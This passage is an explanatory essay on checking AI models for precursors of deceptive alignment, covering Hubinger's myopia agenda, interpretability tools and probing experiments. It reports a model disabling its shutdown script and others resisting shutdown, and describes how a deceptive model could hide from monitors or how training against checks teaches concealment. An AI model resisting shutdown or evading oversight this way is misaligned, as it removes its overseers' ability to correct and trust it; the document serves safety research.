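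Concealment can also arise without any intent to conceal. Suppose a network stores a prediction about next month in one neuron, which is read by both the overseer's tool and a later layer that needs the prediction to do the task well. When the prediction is 5, that neuron and its neighbour have activations (5, 0). If the developers penalise what the tool reads, training could delete the prediction, but the model would then do worse at its task. Training could instead change the weights so that the earlier layer writes (0, 5) and the later layer reads the second neuron. The tool would then read zero, while the model would still use the prediction and get the same task score.

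A commenter on the framework worried that training on the predicate would teach a model to appear to satisfy it. Hubinger replied that the predicate only has to work until the model becomes deceptive. He thought the problem before then was ordinary overfitting, in which training exploits quirks of the overseer's tools, and that it was solvable. But that still leaves a lot to solve. In the example, the overseer approved none of the 300 safe but unacceptable models, but training against its approval amounts to a search for exceptions. Hubinger called progress on tools that still work when models are trained against them "essentially nonexistent" in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022).

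Developers could keep the check out of the loss and use it only as a test. This is safer, but if they retrain until a model passes, they are still selecting for models that pass without having the property. Ten rounds of retraining select for such models far more weakly than a million training steps would.

### What the property may cost

Useless properties that rule out deception are easy to find. One is "the model always outputs nothing," which is also easy to verify. Hubinger therefore adds two competitiveness conditions.

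The performance competitiveness condition requires the best model in the effective model space to perform nearly as well as the best safe model. In the example, this means comparing the best of the 550 with the best of the 900. The comparison excludes the 100 unsafe models because if only a deceptive model can do a job, the developers have to accept worse performance or look for a different kind of model.

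This condition conflicts with the need for a buffer. A wider buffer gives more warning, but it also rules out more safe models, possibly including the best ones. Hubinger also warns against a predicate that specifies exactly how a model should work. People use machine learning because they can't write such a specification, so models that had to meet one could do only what their developers already know how to specify.

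The training competitiveness condition requires that the check not make training much harder or slower, so the predicate should ideally need only a few simple facts from the transparency tools. A check that required complete reverse engineering at every step would fail this condition even if it were perfectly accurate.

### Is a precursor easier to check than deception?

Hubinger gives five reasons to check for a precursor such as long-term planning and not for deception itself. They are of very unequal quality.

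His weakest reason is Rice's theorem, which he cites as showing that it is undecidable whether a program is deceptive. The theorem is that no procedure can take any program and always decide correctly whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If a perfect deception detector existed, you could add to any program a deceptive act that happens only after the program finishes, then use the detector to find out whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this in general.

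An overseer needs an answer about one network, which, unlike an arbitrary program, does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and then stops. If the inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so in principle someone could try them all. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments gives about $10^{4699}$ inputs that are 1,000 fragments long. An agent that runs in a loop with an outside memory is closer to a general program, but any real deployment has limited time and memory. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, which Rice's theorem doesn't cover.

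Rice's theorem also gives no reason to check for a precursor instead of deception itself. If it ruled out checking whether a model's behaviour is deceptive, it would also rule out checking any precursor that is a fact about what the model computes. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about how a program is written, such as whether it has memory that lasts from one episode to the next, but deceptive alignment also depends partly on how a model works inside. When Hubinger discusses tools for models that aren't deceptive, he only requires the tools to handle the sorts of models that normal training produces. That is a sensible standard, and Rice's theorem doesn't make it impossible to meet.

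Another of his reasons is that finding no deception shows only that the model isn't deceptive *yet*. This is true, but finding no long-term planning has the same limit. Long-term planning is still more useful to test for because, as a precursor, it should appear while there is still time to change course, but only if there is a real gap between its appearance and that of deception.

He also says that someone looking for deception has to work against a model that is hiding it. This is his best reason, because a model that plans far ahead but isn't deceptive has no motive to hide its planning. But this helps only if the model isn't already deceptive, which is part of what the overseer wants to find out. If the overseer tests a finished model without knowing how it developed, the model may already be deceptive and hide its long-term planning too.

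His fourth reason is that detection may work at first and then fail once models get better at hiding. This is a bigger problem if the change is sudden. Developers would have many examples to learn from if clumsy deception came long before skilful deception, but none if a model went from not deceiving to deceiving well within a few training steps.

The last reason is that training against a deception detector may teach the model to deceive better. Training against a precursor check can also teach concealment, as the two-neuron example shows, but that concealment comes only from the training algorithm, which doesn't plan, and not from the model as well. Hubinger expects this to be easier to deal with, although the algorithm has the advantages of direct access to every weight and, generally, much more computing power than the model uses when it runs.

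These reasons support checking for a precursor throughout training, starting from a model known not to be deceptive, much more than they support checking for one in a finished model of unknown history.

### Myopia as the candidate property

Hubinger's favourite candidate for this property was myopia. Roughly, a myopic model doesn't give up anything now to gain something later, so it should have no reason to behave well in training while waiting for a chance to act differently.

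Mark Xu and Hubinger explored the difficulties in *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021). They imagine an agent with a button that gives it 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 points in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive model does, so Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press it. However, even an agent that cares only about the current episode may not press it.

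This can happen, for example, if the agent reasons about its predecessors. It knows that the agent in the previous episode thought the same way and probably made the same choice. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so its total is $1 - 10 = -9$. If it holds back, its predecessor probably did too, so its total is 0. An agent that accepts this reasoning will hold back for its own immediate benefit.

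Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it assigns probability $p$ to being past step 1,000, its expected gain from pressing is $1 - 10p$, which is negative when $p$ is above 10%. A model that is unsure whether it is in training or deployment could reason similarly.

In a stranger case, the agent can either take 1 point and end the game, or lose 1 point and give its predecessor 10. A myopic agent has a reason to accept the loss if it suspects that it exists only as a simulation inside its predecessor, which is deciding whether to let it exist, even though taking the point looks obviously right for such an agent.

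Xu and Hubinger's simplest objection is that an agent could have the myopic goal of *not pressing the button*. More generally, every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. A model can therefore be myopic and unsafe, so strictly speaking, myopia fails the basic acceptability condition. They doubt this will matter much in practice, since a goal such as "do well at training" seems more complicated than most training objectives, and they see no way for training to reach it gradually. The predicate therefore depends on another premise about training.

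They suggested giving agents a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, so that they ignore bargains with their past and future copies and never consider where or when they are. A commenter found it ominous to rely on keeping an AI stupid in some ways while it surpasses people in others, and thought this might be about as hard as aligning the AI. Another argued that current reinforcement learning already discourages some of these bargains if developers train agents in similar enough situations, but was still concerned about agents that are uncertain about their own situation and agents that change how they make decisions.

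It is also hard to produce myopia by training for it, because myopic training can still reward thinking ahead. Suppose a teacher scores each move in a chess game separately, according to how likely it is to lead to a win. A student who wants a good score on the current move alone still has to think many moves ahead.

The chess student also shows why the definition matters. Many useful tasks require predictions about the distant future, so "the model makes no long-term predictions" would rule out too many good models. The property has to be about how the model uses its predictions, which is harder to check.

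Hubinger's way around this was a model that imitates people. It would output its prediction of what a person would answer if they could consult copies of themselves who have the same kind of help. The people being imitated can think about the long term, while the model's only objective is to imitate them well now. One objection is that the long-term planning has merely moved into what the model imitates. The model's safety would then depend on whether that planning is safe, and confirming that the model is myopic would not show whether it is.

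### Why the agenda stopped

Hubinger published the agenda as a draft he had stopped working on, with a list of points on which he had changed his mind. He had come to think that understanding myopia carefully was less important than improving interpretability in general, and that interpretability would have to go through several separate levels before it could support a scheme like his. He also preferred training stories for thinking about alignment. The list gives no single reason for stopping, but these changes are enough to explain it, since he now considered his predicate, myopia, less important and lacked the tools to verify any predicate.

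He no longer thought charting paths through model space was necessarily a good way to think about what training favours. This revision does the most damage to the framework, because those paths are what kept training away from the 40 unsafe models. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* contrasts two possibilities. If training is highly path-dependent, early interventions can strongly affect how a model turns out, so it makes sense to steer around a danger zone. If it isn't, other things more or less fix the end result, and training might end at a deceptive model with a low loss whatever the overseer did early on. Nobody has settled which is closer to the truth for large models, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* agenda still lists how training dynamics shape generalisation as a research area.

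Hubinger also wrote that large language models "currently have the correct notion of myopia". This was reasonable at the time, because training a model only to predict existing text does not reward it for making later text easier to predict. The claim is less reassuring now that developers also use reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the reward for an action may come many steps later. His own work went in another direction, and in December 2024 he discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2024), describing experiments at Anthropic that deliberately create misaligned models and test whether the misalignment can be removed.

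### Understanding a part or checking the whole

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* describes the levels Hubinger had in mind. He distinguishes best-case transparency, where researchers pick a piece of a model and work out what it does, as in the work on curve detectors, from worst-case transparency, where they establish whether something exists *anywhere* in the model. Researchers need worst-case transparency to show that something is absent.

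A commenter found these names confusing and proposed "partial" and "comprehensive" instead. The new names are better, because "best-case" sounds like an optimistic assumption about the model, when the distinction is about how much of the model a claim covers. With them, Hubinger's eight levels fit in a small table:

| | Inspect a trained model | Understand how training produced it | Keep working when developers train against the tools |
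|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Comprehensive, model not deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Comprehensive, model deceptive | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Level 7 appears twice because Hubinger suspects that the only way to understand a deceptive model is to watch how training produces it.

The tools at levels 4 and 5 work only if the model isn't deceptive, and they can't be used to check whether it is. Level 6 may avoid this problem because it would let developers enforce a precursor check throughout training. Hubinger says that at this level he would start to believe that solving alignment is "solidly within reach". He adds that a short planning horizon may not be enough, since a model could act as if it had a long one by cooperating with later versions of itself.

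Hubinger expects level 7 to be harder than level 6 because a deceptive model can think about how to avoid detection, even without knowing how its own activations work. For example, it could resolve to act aligned until something very strange happens, and have few deceptive thoughts until then. He compares this to people learning to beat a lie detector by changing how they think.

The commenter also disagreed with Hubinger about how to reach comprehensive transparency. Hubinger thought that progress on individual parts would help a good deal, but the commenter thought it would mostly miss the hard part. In the commenter's view, researchers first need a way to find chunks of a network that interact with the rest only through a limited channel. If they could rule out every other interaction, they could check the channel and ignore most of what happens inside the chunk, which would make claims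 of absence much easier to test. But if Steiner is right that networks leak, few chunks will be this isolated, and researchers will need a separate argument about the remaining connections.

### Has anyone verified such a property in a large model?

Probably no one has yet verified a property that rules out the danger, at least in the sense that Hubinger's framework requires. They would have to show that the property holds across the whole model, that it excludes the danger, and that training hasn't just taught the model to pass the check. In 2022, Hubinger described work on comprehensive inspection as "few and far between", even for models that aren't deceptive. Three years later, the debate sketch still lacked its exploration guarantee because suitable tools weren't available.

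Full proof may also be the wrong standard. In its sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is "probably infeasible", and asks instead for a clear argument that ideally bounds the probability of catastrophe. An acceptability predicate could be part of such an argument even if no one has proved that it holds. Developers would need to estimate how often the check passes a model that lacks the property, including when the model is trying to pass.

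## Turning the property into a measurable prediction

To turn a property such as "the model represents that it is being tested" into a measurable prediction, a researcher has to decide where in the network to look, how the activations there should differ between tests and ordinary use, and how altering them should change the model's behaviour.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Most checks of this kind start from pairs of prompts. The researcher takes requests from safety tests, rewrites each one as a real user might send it, and runs the model on both versions. For each prompt, they record the activations at one layer and one position in the text, such as the last word before the model answers.

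Ideally, the two prompts in a pair differ only in whether they are tests. If the tests are also longer, or end in multiple-choice options, the activations will differ for those reasons too. The check might then detect that a prompt looks like an exam, which a model can represent without also representing that it is being tested.

A usable prediction might be that, at layer 20, a classifier trained on half of the pairs will correctly sort at least 90% of the prompts in the other half, and that removing the information the classifier uses will make the model treat tests and real requests alike. Either part could turn out to be false. Trying every layer and reporting the best one weakens the prediction, so researchers should choose the layer beforehand or use a separate set of prompts to choose it.

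### Four measurements on two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and a researcher has two requests, A and B, each in two versions, one presented as a test and the other as a message from a user. (The numbers here are invented.) The later layers add the two activations and subtract 3 to get a caution score. If the score is above zero, the model takes special care over its answer. The researcher does not know this rule.

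| Prompt | Activations $h$ | Caution score |
|---|---|---|
| A, as a test | (6, 3) | 6 |
| B, as a test | (2, 3) | 2 |
| A, from a user | (3, −1) | −1 |
| B, from a user | (−1, −1) | −5 |

The simplest measurement is a contrast direction, the difference between the mean activations of the two groups:

$$d = \mu_{\text{test}} - \mu_{\text{user}} = (4, 3) - (1, -1) = (3, 4)$$

The vector $d$ has length 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is $v = d/5 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. To score a prompt, the researcher computes $v \cdot h$, which is 6.0 and 3.6 for the tests and 1.0 and −1.4 for the user messages. A cut-off of 2.3, halfway between the group averages, sorts all four correctly.

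A linear probe is a classifier that learns its own weights $w$ and constant $b$:

$$p(\text{test}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

If training favours the widest gap between the groups, this probe uses only the second neuron. With $w = (0, 2)$ and $b = -2$, it gives both tests a probability of 98% and both user messages 2%. The first neuron has zero weight because it differs more between requests A and B than between tests and user messages.

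The probe and the contrast direction both sort the prompts perfectly, but they read different things. To find out what the model uses, the researcher has to change the activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = -5$, the test version of A moves from (6, 3) to (3, −1), and the test version of B moves from (2, 3) to (−1, −1). These are exactly the activations the model has when the same requests come from users, so it stops taking special care.

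Ablation by projection removes whatever lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

For the test version of B this gives $(2, 3) - 3.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.16,\ 0.12)$, and the user version of B moves to the same point. Both versions of A move to (2.4, −1.8). Tests and user messages can therefore no longer be distinguished in later layers using these two neurons. All the caution scores are now below zero, so the model is careless on both tests and user messages.

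That carelessness results partly from where zero happens to lie along $v$. The researcher could instead set every prompt's reading along $v$ to 2.3, the average for the four prompts. Tests and user messages would again produce identical scores, but the scores would be 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B, and the model would be careful with everyone. The researcher should therefore predict that an ablation will remove the *difference* in behaviour. Which behaviour remains depends on the value the researcher chooses.

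Ablating the probe's direction, which sets the second neuron to zero, is less successful. The tests become (6, 0) and (2, 0), with scores of 3 and −1. The model is still careful with the test version of A because the first neuron, which the probe didn't need, also carries some of the information. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model's caution depends only partly on recognising tests.

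### Patching, and the size of a push

In activation patching, which needs no direction, researchers copy some of the model's activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In the example, copying only the second neuron's activation from a user message into the matching test changes (2, 3) to (2, −1), which makes the model careless with B. The same patch changes (6, 3) to (6, −1), and the model stays careful with A. By patching one component at a time, researchers can trace where a difference between two prompts affects the answer.

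Patched values come from real runs, whereas a large steering push can take a network far outside its normal range. With $\alpha = -50$, the test version of B would land at (−28, −37), and we would learn little from the model's behaviour there about how it normally works. But patching copies everything that differs between the prompts at that point, including the effect of length if the test is longer than the user message.

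Steering can show that a direction is able to change behaviour, while ablation shows whether behaviour on a given prompt depended on that direction. A premise about causes usually requires evidence of that dependence.

### Sparse autoencoders, for when nobody knows what to look for

All of these methods except patching need labelled examples of the property, and patching needs matched prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to find the missing curve detectors, need neither. From an activation $h$, they compute a list of features $f$ and a rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$:

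$$f = \max(0,\; W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training an autoencoder keeps the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ between an activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$ small, while penalising the use of many features at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and name it. They might find a feature that responds to tests, and could then steer with its direction or ablate it. However, the reconstruction is never exact, and the property may be in the part that is missing. Larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error.

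Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then made them a lower priority. The team had mostly measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of features, but found it hard to tell how much an improvement on that measure mattered. It learned more from trying them on specific tasks. It had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to handle new kinds of data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Results on making models forget chosen knowledge were similarly poor. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, sparse autoencoders did not work better than simple steering vectors. The DeepMind team mentions one favorable result, in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though not in English-only data.

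The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person or place, or a hidden goal. But when researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for that purpose. This is the case in a targeted check, so the advice favours contrast directions and probes. Sparse autoencoders are more useful before the check, to work out which premises to worry about, or afterwards, to search for mechanisms the argument overlooked.

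### Asking about activations in words

A newer group of tools translates activations into text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder symbols and a question. At each placeholder, where the oracle's own activations are $h$, the researchers add an activation $u$ taken from the model under study:

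$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

This keeps the direction of $u$ but discards its length, so (2, 3) and (4, 6) give the oracle the same input. The oracle was trained on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a text was positive, what instructions the model had received, and which words came just before or after. Nobody can supply known answers about what a model believes, so using an oracle to identify beliefs relies on its training carrying over to a new kind of question.

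It carries over to some extent. One experiment used models that give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompts the model beat the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues also report that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

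An oracle's stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on secret words, and the share of correct answers ranged from 17% to 65%. In one case, an oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. When the researchers sampled twenty answers to each question, 75% of the samples agreed on the right answer but only 10% on the wrong one. Scoring a fixed list of possible words worked better still, and more than doubled accuracy on some oracles. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of layer. One oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the network, and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

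*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies a fixed list to the property in the example. It asks an oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compares the scores the oracle assigns to the two words. It also asks with the words in the opposite order, in case the oracle tends to score the last word higher. The comparison gives researchers a number they can make predictions about. But a forced choice returns an answer even when the activation contains nothing relevant, so the result must be compared with results for activations from neutral text.

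Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid asking a question at all. They train one model to describe an activation in a short text $z$, and a second model to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the error

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

The trained systems account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. A description that mentions tests unprompted is better evidence than an oracle's answer to a question about tests, because the question can introduce the idea.

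These descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were also more reliable when they recurred at several positions in the text. They could only check claims about the text the model was reading, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was thinking. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, recommends corroborating such findings with other methods.

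A low reconstruction error doesn't solve this problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev on a closely related system. The descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

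Researchers have tried several ways to make invention easier to catch:

- *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, and also scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor, which did not train alongside the describer.
- *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) compresses activations into a few active concepts, and trains a decoder to predict upcoming text from them. A researcher can then look at which concepts the decoder had to work with.
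- Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first reconstruct the source text from an activation and then have a separate model answer questions about it, so people can read the intermediate text.

Zhao and colleagues' approach suits questions about what the model has read, but is poorly suited to the property here. If the reconstructed text is obviously an exam, the question-answering model will answer that it was a test, whether or not the model under study recognized it as one.

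A decoder can also fail to report a concept that the activation represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation represents a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words, so a "no" from an oracle is weak evidence of absence. Decoders also take more compute than contrast directions. For a model with 27 billion parameters, most of the training of a natural language autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and each description is about 500 tokens long. Reading a contrast direction takes one multiplication per neuron and a sum.

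### A ladder of evidence

Results from these instruments support claims of increasing strength:

| Claim | Instruments that can support it | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The property can be read out | Contrast direction, probe, sparse autoencoder, decoder | Random labels, and a baseline that sees only the text |
| 2. Behaviour depends on it | Ablation, patching, steering | Random directions of equal size |
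| 3. Both hold on new kinds of input | The same instruments, without retraining | Kinds of input chosen in advance |
| 4. No other mechanism does the same job | None alone; repeated ablation comes closest | A fresh probe after each ablation |

A decoder alone is evidence only that people can read the property out, but it can suggest an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that included a formula rewarding even numbers, and asked it for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They took the description of an activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number.

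This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's choice, because the edit changed only the part of the description about the reward. But the reward's effect was fragile to begin with, since it varied with small details of the prompt and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

New kinds of input can separate measurements that agreed before. Suppose the researcher tries a coding test, and the activations are (−1, 3). The probe assigns a 98% probability to the prompt being a test. The score on the contrast direction is 1.8, below the cut-off of 2.3, so that method classifies the prompt as a user message. The caution score is −1, so the model takes no special care. The probe still classifies the test correctly, but its output no longer predicts the model's behaviour. More prompts like the first four, however many, would not have revealed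 this.

The last claim is the hardest to support, because removing one mechanism may leave another that has the same effect. After ablating the probe's direction in the example, a second probe on the first neuron could still sort three of the four original prompts correctly. Researchers can keep removing the direction the latest probe uses until a newly trained probe does no better than chance, and then check whether the difference in behaviour has gone. Even then, linear probes miss some patterns completely. For example, if tests produced (1, 1) and (−1, −1) while user messages produced (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the two groups would have the same mean and no straight line would separate them. Later layers might also recompute whether the prompt is a test, using other positions in the text that the researcher did not change.

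Claims of absence need this last kind of evidence. A behaviour that survives an ablation may rely on the many weak connections that Steiner described.

### Random labels and random directions

A probe can succeed because it is good at learning, even if the activations contain nothing special. There are 16 ways to label the four prompts in the example as "test" or "user", and a straight line can reproduce 14 of them, so sorting those prompts perfectly is almost no evidence. With the thousands of neurons in a real layer, a linear probe can fit practically any labelling of a few hundred prompts, so only its accuracy on prompts outside the training set counts as evidence.

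Even that can mislead if a probe memorises things that recur. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. They defined

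$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could also learn the meaningless tags almost perfectly. Its accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

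*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to how Hewitt and Liang built the control task. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe can succeed just by memorising words. This makes the control less like the real task, though it still measures how much a probe can memorise.

In the example, the equivalent risk is that a probe memorises prompt templates. A researcher could test for this by giving each template a random label and measuring how well a probe learns the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success partly from position. One control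 gives all states at the same position the same random label, to measure how much a probe gains from position information. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this second control, so they were using more than position.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but a probe can be highly selective while reading something else. If every test prompt is longer than every user message, a probe that reads length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Random labels test for memorisation, but only better prompts can rule out length as the explanation.

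Interventions need a different control, since any large enough disturbance can change what a model does. In the example, a push of 5 units in either direction along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to $v$, leaves the model careful with both tests, while the same push along $-v$ makes it careless. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to $v$, so researchers can push equally far along many random directions and compare the results. A random direction may have no effect on anything, so a stricter comparison would use the direction of a related property, such as formality.

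### Black-box baselines and simple methods

A black-box baseline uses only a model's inputs and outputs. For a probe that detects tests, the obvious baseline is to show the prompts to another language model and ask which ones look like tests. If that model does as well as the probe, the prompts alone are enough to identify the tests, and the probe's accuracy is little evidence that the model under study has also identified them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tasks they used to measure how informative their descriptions were.

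Another baseline is to ask the model whether the conversation was a test. Its answer may be unreliable because the question may prompt it to put together clues it had not used during the conversation, and because a deceptive model may lie.

Google DeepMind's team recommends starting with the simplest and cheapest methods, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning, and moving to complicated ones only if those fail. It gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro solving maths problems in a computer terminal. The model learned that it would be shut down before it finished, and sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction came first. They added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then always complied. Nobody had to inspect its activations. (In later work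 by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.)

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects to judging interpretability in this way. It argues that methods that use a model's internals take more work but have to compete with black-box methods on the same score, so researchers will keep whatever improves the score, even if it teaches them nothing about the model. This is a reasonable worry about how a field chooses its projects, but it matters less for a targeted check, where someone has already chosen the premise to test and an experiment that takes little work is enough if it settles the premise.

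The objection is stronger when the premise concerns a model that may be hiding something. On an honest model, asking questions may work as well as using a probe and take far less work. But if the two methods perform equally well on honest models, we can't conclude from that which would still work on a model with a reason to lie.

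## Testing claims about learned search, planning and goals in small networks

The argument for deceptive alignment assumes a model that has a goal and searches for actions that serve it. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer, but nobody had an example. Researchers have since looked for planning, goals and learning algorithms inside networks small enough to examine closely. They usually found something, but it was often unclear whether it was the goal-directed search that the argument assumes.

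### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. DRC, a network design from 2019, plays Sokoban very well and solves more levels when given a few extra computation steps before its first move. That looks like planning, but nobody gave the network a model of the game or a search procedure, and a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

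In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to play the box-pushing game Sokoban makes plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They predicted that, for every square of the board, the network would represent the direction (if any) in which the agent will next push a box off the square and the direction (if any) from which the agent will next step onto it. These representations are easy to look for because the activations in each of the network's three layers form a grid that lines up with the board, with 32 numbers per square.

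A linear probe that read the 32 numbers for one square predicted both facts far better than a probe that read the board itself. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations hardly helped, so the network keeps its information about a square mostly at that square. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well as it computed.

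For the causal test, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the first move of the long route to the square where it begins. When they made these changes in the third layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% is an average over five random probes with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have worked quite often. A control with only one random direction could therefore have been very misleading.

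*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) ran a harder version of this test on a network of the same design, with 1.29 million parameters, using difficult levels and trying to change arbitrary steps of the plan. A probe for box directions predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers changed the box direction represented in the network, the agent pushed the box accordingly 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if success in any of the three other directions counts. For the agent's own direction, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. The two teams' numbers aren't directly comparable because their interventions and measures differed, but the near-perfect result on handcrafted levels clearly doesn't mean that the agent's represented path controls its moves in general. In most cases, the network also returned to a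 better plan once the researchers stopped interfering.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished between having a plan and searching for one. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They found that the network has a plan, but concluded with "low confidence" that it does not search for one. They could not find a value for each plan in the activations, and extra computing time did not help most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions. They admitted that the network might be searching in some way they had not thought of.

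### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

A year later, the same research group found a simpler description, reported in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Each layer of the network stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The group inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold the plan, which can be read directly from their activations without a probe. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

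They could then read the planning method from the weights. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 5, so the agent has to push right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In an idealised version, weights that process the picture activate the "right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target. Other weights copy activation one square forward from the box and one square backward from the target, which activates squares 2 and 3 and completes the route. If a wall blocks square 3, the network puts a negative activation there. The copying weights spread it back to squares 2 and 1, which cancels the route and lets another one develop. If two routes compete for the same box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

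The ablation test removed the information a channel carried over from earlier steps but let the channel recompute from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers repeated the test on a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%. They also used their explanation to extend the network's abilities. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they multiplied the copying weights by 1.4 to keep longer routes stable. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other independently trained networks.

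Direct reading also made the interventions more effective. Editing the path channels for the agent's movement changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for interventions using the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A researcher with only the probe could have concluded that the network barely used its predicted path.

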